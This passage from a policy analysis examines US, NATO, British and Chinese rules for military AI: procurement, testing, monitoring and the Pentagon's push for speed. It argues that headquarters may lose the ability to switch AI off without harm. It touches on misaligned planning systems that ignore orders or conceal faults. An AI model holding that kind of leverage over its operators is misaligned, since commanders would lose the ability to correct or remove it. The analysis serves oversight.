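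| Governable principle | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms | No | Off switch only |
| NSPM-11 | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms | No | Partly; more vendors, less vendor control |
| Section 1061 | Waivers for weapons | No | No | Urgent waivers only | No |
| 2027 bill, Senate | Weapons and attack planning | Records of targeting data | No | Partly; human intervention | Partly; manual control |
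| 2027 bill, House | Adds mission planning | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| Nuclear commitments | Launch decisions | Warning, in the US commitment | No | Yes; a human decides despite the deadline | Partly; separate backups |
| British rules (JSP 936) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not specifically |
| NATO principles | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms | No | Off switch only |
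| Chinese UN position | Weapons only | No | No | No | Weapons must be stoppable |

The most detailed American requirements cover weapons, while the rules that apply to intelligence and logistics are general. Several analysts conclude that decision support is the main gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the spread of modern AI into more kinds of military work is a more urgent problem than autonomy itself.

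The 2023 directive requires a drone to pass tests for unexpected behaviour but doesn't require them for software that ranks targets for a whole theatre, even though the software can influence a thousand strikes in a day and a single drone may carry out one. Annett and Giordano observe that human judgment remains active and visible when AI works as an analytic tool, and that more autonomous systems change how people take part in a decision. The directive's distinction between the drone and the ranking software assumes the simpler arrangement, in which software informs and a person decides.

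Defenders of the boundary can reply that a person still has to order the strike, and that the law of war and the rules of engagement bind her whatever software she uses. The Pentagon takes this view and holds the operator and the chain of command responsible. Extending the directive to planning and analysis programs could also prove impractical, because the armed forces use too many for three senior officials to examine each one twice. The officials would either delay useful software or approve it without much thought. A rule limited to systems that nominate targets, allocate forces or supply most of a commander's intelligence would be easier to apply.

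Changing the definition alone wouldn't be enough. If the Pentagon classed targeting software as a weapon system but kept the current categories, software that leaves the final selection to an officer would probably count as semi-autonomous. It would then have to meet the design and testing requirements, which would be an improvement, but it would be exempt from the senior reviews.

The timing of the reviews is a more basic problem, and covering every system would not fix it. They take place before fielding, when a headquarters still has the planners who did the work by hand and the system has almost no leverage. Two years later the planners have gone, and nobody has to review the system again unless someone changes it substantially. Apart from nuclear command's backups, the Senate's demand for manual control is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a fallback. A missile battery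 needs a switch and a trained crew for that, but a planning system would need officers who can still match tankers to aircraft, and the draft doesn't appear to require anyone to keep them.

The directive already requires the Pentagon to show by testing that people can reprogram a weapon quickly. A better rule could follow that model and require a headquarters to test how long it takes to resume its most important work with a system switched off. A yearly test would show when that time had grown from, say, five days to 20, while there was still someone left to train replacements.

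## What is publicly known about procurement and testing

No public record shows the Pentagon testing how long a headquarters would take to resume its work without an AI system. Before a model reaches a headquarters, officials sign a contract for it, security staff approve it for a network, and testers try it out. Once a unit is using it, the supplier sends newer versions. Public documents and audits contain a little information about each stage, mostly about how well a system works or what an enemy could do to it.

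### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the pace for all these stages in a strategy memo of 9 January 2026. It orders the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, to become an "AI-first" force. Four of its instructions affect how the Pentagon buys and tests models:

- The Pentagon's AI office must arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. This becomes a primary criterion for buying a model.
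- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must include "any lawful use" terms, so that a supplier can't forbid something the law allows.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The memo lists testing and certification among the areas where it wants obstacles removed.
- Officials must treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

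Directive 3000.09 and the governable principle are Pentagon policy, not statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive them. But the directive has its own waiver procedure, and there is no public report of the board waiving either the directive or the principle.

The memo doesn't define "imperfect alignment". AI researchers would take it to mean models that pursue the wrong aims, but Hegseth may have meant imperfect agreement between Pentagon offices. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes a January speech in which he used the same phrase and complained about "staffing and committee cycles". Either way, he wants officials to deploy systems before settling every doubt.

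There is a serious case for buying AI models faster, because commercial models improve within months and a force that takes two years to buy one may face an enemy with a much better one. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," Hegseth told senators, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. He also thinks slow purchasing shifts risk onto troops. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes him as wanting "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

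Suppose a force strikes 300 targets a day and its current model contributes to a mistake in 1% of the strikes, or three a day. A new model would halve that. Delaying the new model for another 60 days of testing would then allow 90 mistakes that it would have prevented. If there is a 10% chance that the new model has a serious fault that the tests would find, the extra testing is worthwhile only if the fault would otherwise do more harm than 900 such mistakes.

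How much harm the fault does depends largely on how hard the system is to remove. A headquarters that can go back to its old model in a day can take the risk of hurrying, while one with no fallback may have to keep using the faulty model until the campaign ends. Hegseth's judgment about risk is therefore much more convincing for systems that are easy to withdraw, but the memo applies it to all of them.

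Parts of the strategy would make systems easier to withdraw. A force that can install a new model in 30 days can probably replace a bad one about as quickly. The memo also tells programme managers to enforce modular architectures, so that another company can connect a component without the main contractor's help.

Other instructions discourage units from keeping ways to work without AI. Units must redesign their work around AI rather than add AI to existing work, so the old methods may disappear. Funding for AI tools will depend mainly on how much people use them and how they affect the mission, and a headquarters that plans by hand one day a week would cut its recorded use by about 14%. The Pentagon will also review funding for exercises that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI". An exercise with the planning system switched off might count as one of these, although a reviewer could reasonably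 decide that it tests the AI as well as any other exercise does.

### Contracts

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published in April 2026, gives the most detailed public account of what goes wrong when the government buys AI. The auditors examined 13 purchases, four at the Pentagon and the rest at the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. The sample shows what kinds of problems occur but not how common they are.

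The Pentagon first funded Maven, one of the purchases, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as soon as possible. Officials at NGA, the imagery agency, later found that they couldn't hold vendors to the weekly deliveries they needed, and they are now adding performance measures before they award the next contracts. They also struggled to decide which rights to data and intellectual property the government needed to keep future competition possible. After a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff, they asked for more training. If the government doesn't secure those rights, K rises, because a new supplier may have to rebuild what the old one owns.

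The Army fared better with the XM-30, an infantry combat vehicle. Some proposals for its AI targeting software included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused and is looking for cheaper terms. Refusing was easy because no crew depended on the software yet. If the Army had received the same bill after training crews to fight with the software for five years, it would have faced the hold-up problem.

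The Pentagon buys some of its most advanced AI through "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from federal purchasing regulations. In July 2025 it signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. These agreements are quicker than ordinary contracts and attract companies that don't normally sell to the government. But the Government Accountability Office has found that they can reduce accountability and transparency, since the protections in an ordinary contract apply only if officials negotiate them.

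The closest thing to a check for dependence at this stage is government-wide guidance from April 2025, which directs agencies to include contract terms on vendor lock-in and to encourage bids that offer portable data and models. The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, which excludes much of the software that matters most here. Even where it does apply, portable records help the next supplier but don't preserve staff's ability to do the work by hand.

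The "any lawful use" terms also apply only to the vendor, so they can't ensure that the model will carry out an order to keep six tankers on the ground.

GAO's main criticism was that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. An office that discovers it can't replace a supplier therefore has no routine way to warn other offices. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy.

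### Security approval

Software needs an authorization to operate before it can run on a military network, which an official grants after examining its security and accepting the remaining risk. This can take a long time. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, reports that the 2026 defence act requires a faster review, and the January strategy asks parts of the Pentagon to accept one another's approvals more quickly. This should make it easier to remove a model, because a rival that one command has approved could soon be available to the others. But if the first reviewer misses a weakness, perhaps nobody will look for it again.

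Section 1513 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to write security standards for companies that develop, deploy, store or host its AI. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers poisoned training data, tampering, theft, insider threats and continuous monitoring, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems. When the Pentagon turns the standards into contract rules, it must weigh their security benefits against how much they would slow AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suspect that the Pentagon will favour speed, based on the January memo.

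The Pentagon had to update Congress on section 1513 by 16 June 2026. It doesn't appear to have published an update. The act neither requires publication nor sets a deadline for finishing the standards.

The threats in section 1513 mostly come from people: an enemy who corrupts a model, a thief who copies it or an employee who betrays the force. None of these includes a model that acquired a bad tendency in ordinary training. The monitoring could still catch it, since a planning system that ignores orders looks much the same whether an enemy or its own training caused the fault. But the section doesn't cover how a unit would manage if monitoring showed that it had to disconnect the system.

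### Testing before use

The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. It now has few staff for its workload. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, Defense News reports. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 45 posts by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later, though some were dropped because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them.

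Oversight is thinnest on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that lets programmes skip many of the usual purchasing steps. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw 15 of about 110 such programmes. Its staff told GAO that the armed services could use fast tracks to avoid tests that the law requires for other programmes. The reorganisation also abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, and added units for cyber and space.

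These figures cover weapons of every kind, and neither source reports how many of the 110 programmes use AI. Fast-track programmes fall outside the office's formal mandate, so the figure of 15 does not indicate a breach of the law. The services also run their own tests. In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and told the office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by statute. GAO warned that weapons would be more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it didn't identify a case of this.

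The shortcomings GAO refers to concern effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality. A planning system could do well on all four and still leave its headquarters helpless when someone switches it off. A system that does very well is more likely to have this effect, because the headquarters will give it more of the work.

In an earlier report (December 2025), GAO made 13 recommendations for modernising the Pentagon's testing policy, such as involving testers when a programme plans its purchases and getting continual feedback from users. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. Collecting feedback would be a good time to ask users what they could still do by hand.

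Testing AI is also harder than testing most equipment. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO, for its April audit, that no well-defined, universal AI tests exist yet. The 30-day target adds to the difficulty. If testers ran 50 realistic trials a day with military staff for the whole month, they would complete 1,500. They would still have about a 47% chance of missing a fault that occurs, on average, once in 2,000 uses. At a headquarters that uses the model 1,000 times a day, that fault would occur about every other day. Automated tests can run far more trials, and companies do much of their own testing before release, but neither shows how a particular staff will come to rely on the model.

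### Section 1533 and the 500-user threshold

In Section 1533, Congress requires a Pentagon team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, documentation, testing, security and ethical principles. The Pentagon must then use the framework to assess its major AI systems.

The timetable is slow by the standards of AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) gives deadlines of 1 June 2026 for setting up the team, 1 June 2027 for the framework and 1 January 2028 for the assessments. Congress, but not the public, is due a briefing after each step, and there seems to be no public confirmation that the team exists. The January strategy sets a 30-day limit for getting a new model to its users. If suppliers release a major model every four months, about six generations will come out between the act's passage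 in December 2025 and the deadline for the first assessments.

The head of the Pentagon's AI office leads the team. Under the January strategy, the same office must remove obstacles to fielding AI and track how fast its leading projects deploy. The head can still assess systems honestly, but a finding that a popular system is too hard to replace would count against the office's own results.

An AI system is "major" under section 1533 only if it meets several conditions, including having at least 500 users a year within the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems, used for the most consequential work, may have only a few users. The definition also excludes systems still solely in research or testing. Congress had a practical reason to limit the definition, since a team could not feasibly assess every chatbot.

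But the number of users is a poor guide to dependence, because AI often lets fewer people do the same work. In the Army's exercises with Maven, about 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000. Maven has far more users than the threshold, but a separate system built to do that work for a single cell of 20 would need no assessment under section 1533, even though the command would have lost about 99% of the people who could do the work without it.

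A better test would measure how many people a unit would need to replace the system. The act lets the team add other elements to the framework, which could include this test, but the definition of a major system would still exclude the cell of 20 unless Congress changed it.

### Monitoring after a system enters service

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of 14 October 2026, looks at how the Pentagon supervises AI in practice. Officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that the officials thought the true number was probably higher.

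The Pentagon's AI office sets policy on "responsible AI", its term for keeping AI safe and trustworthy, and the armed services and agencies carry it out. The division in charge of this policy had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. Those three staff members are supposed to help the people who review the 378 uses.

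Other parts of the programme had stalled. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the council coordinating this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were unfinished in April 2026. The Marine Corps told GAO that tools for responsible AI weren't available on classified systems. The Air Force complained that suppliers reveal too little about the data and algorithms behind their models.

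GAO also surveyed ten military organisations about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Six organisations had identified risks in operational use. Four reported that none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three didn't know.

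The answer about monitoring matters most for leverage, because without monitoring a commander may learn of a fault only by accident. But ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. The survey also took place in summer 2025, before the January strategy, so it can't show what the strategy has changed.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter defining its responsibilities and how often it meets, and deal with the shortage of staff. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. NPR confirmed with GAO that the Pentagon had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the tenets carry less weight than a formal instruction because they come from a memo.

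Neither recommendation concerns fallbacks. With monitoring, a headquarters would know that the tankers had taken off, but the council could meet every week without discussing who would plan the next day's flights if the system stopped.

On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, at President Trump's direction. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), existing programmes continue as before, and the office still supports Maven.

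### Updates

The public record has the least detail on what happens when a unit receives a newer model. The January strategy calls for rapid updates at every level of the force, but it doesn't require units to keep the previous version ready or to show that they can revert to it.

Frequent updates could reduce the leverage of any single model, because a headquarters that changes models every few months gets used to switching, and no model has years to become irreplaceable. But the staff practise replacing one model with another, not working without any, so they may still be unable to do tasks such as matching tankers to aircraft by hand. Experience with switching won't help if the models share a fault or an attack cuts the connection to all of them.

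### A committee that could ask the right question

The AI Futures Steering Committee, created by Section 1535, is the only body with a clear mandate to examine this problem, and it may not have met yet. Its members include the deputy defense secretary and the second-ranking officers of the armed services. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must draft policy and assess how AI will affect commanders, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". It must also analyse effects on training and resources, so it could reasonably ask how an override would affect a headquarters with no planners left.

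The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it had done so. In March Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth about the committee and asked for a briefing within 60 days. His main interest was competition with China, according to his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026).

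The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The report may contain little detail, because the committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once a quarter, so it might meet three or four times before the deadline. The committee will then continue until the end of 2027 with no further deadlines. Still, the report will be the first published document in which the Pentagon is legally required to discuss whether commanders can override advanced AI.

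### NATO, Britain and China

Even less is public about other militaries. NATO bought its version of Maven in March 2025, six months after defining what it needed, and described the purchase as one of the fastest in its history. It didn't publish the price or any plan for working without the system. If NATO had to remove the system, its members would also need a common replacement or have to go back to sharing information between separate national systems.

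Britain's Ministry of Defence awarded Palantir a contract worth about £240 million around the end of 2025 without an open competition. A direct award can mean that the buyer already depends on the supplier, or that it is satisfied and in a hurry. The ministry has published its rules for AI, in JSP 936, but not most of its records of how particular systems performed under them, so outsiders can compare British policy with American policy but can't make the same comparison for British practice.

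Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have studied more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military posted in 2023 and 2024. Such notices show who sold what to whom, but not how much authority a system has, how the military tested it or whether a unit could manage without it. The military also doesn't post its most sensitive contracts.

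### What is not public

Most of the facts needed to apply the removal-cost model are secret. Unlike most federal agencies, the Pentagon doesn't have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, and GAO's auditors chose their Pentagon cases from a classified list. The January strategy has a classified annex of special projects. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want the renamed AI office to share more with the public, as its predecessor did.

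| Not public | What outsiders can't conclude |
|---|---|
| Projects in the strategy's classified annex | Whether the most sensitive systems have more authority than the known ones |
| A full inventory of AI uses | Which headquarters rely on the same model |
| Each system's permissions | What a misaligned system could withhold, alter or trigger |
| Any waivers from the Barrier Removal Board | Which checks a system skipped |
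| Test results for models on classified networks | Whether testers saw disobedience or concealment |
| Fallback plans and the staff assigned to them | How much work would continue without the system (v) |
| Results of any switch-off tests | How long recovery would take (T) and how risky the change would be (K) |
| Reports of faults that units decided to tolerate | Whether structural leverage already exists |

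Nobody outside the armed forces can therefore estimate with any confidence how much disruption removing a real military AI system would cause. The two invented headquarters, one with a practised fallback and one without, would look identical in the public record. The Pentagon may have fallbacks that it hasn't published. Its off-switch rules are no reason for reassurance, because they don't show whether a command could use the switch without serious harm to its operations.

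Some of this secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew that a headquarters needed 20 days to recover would know what to attack. But the Pentagon could publish less sensitive facts, such as how many headquarters ran a switch-off exercise in the past year and how many met their own target for recovery. GAO's auditors already have access to classified material, so Congress could ask them to check the exercises and report the totals without naming units.
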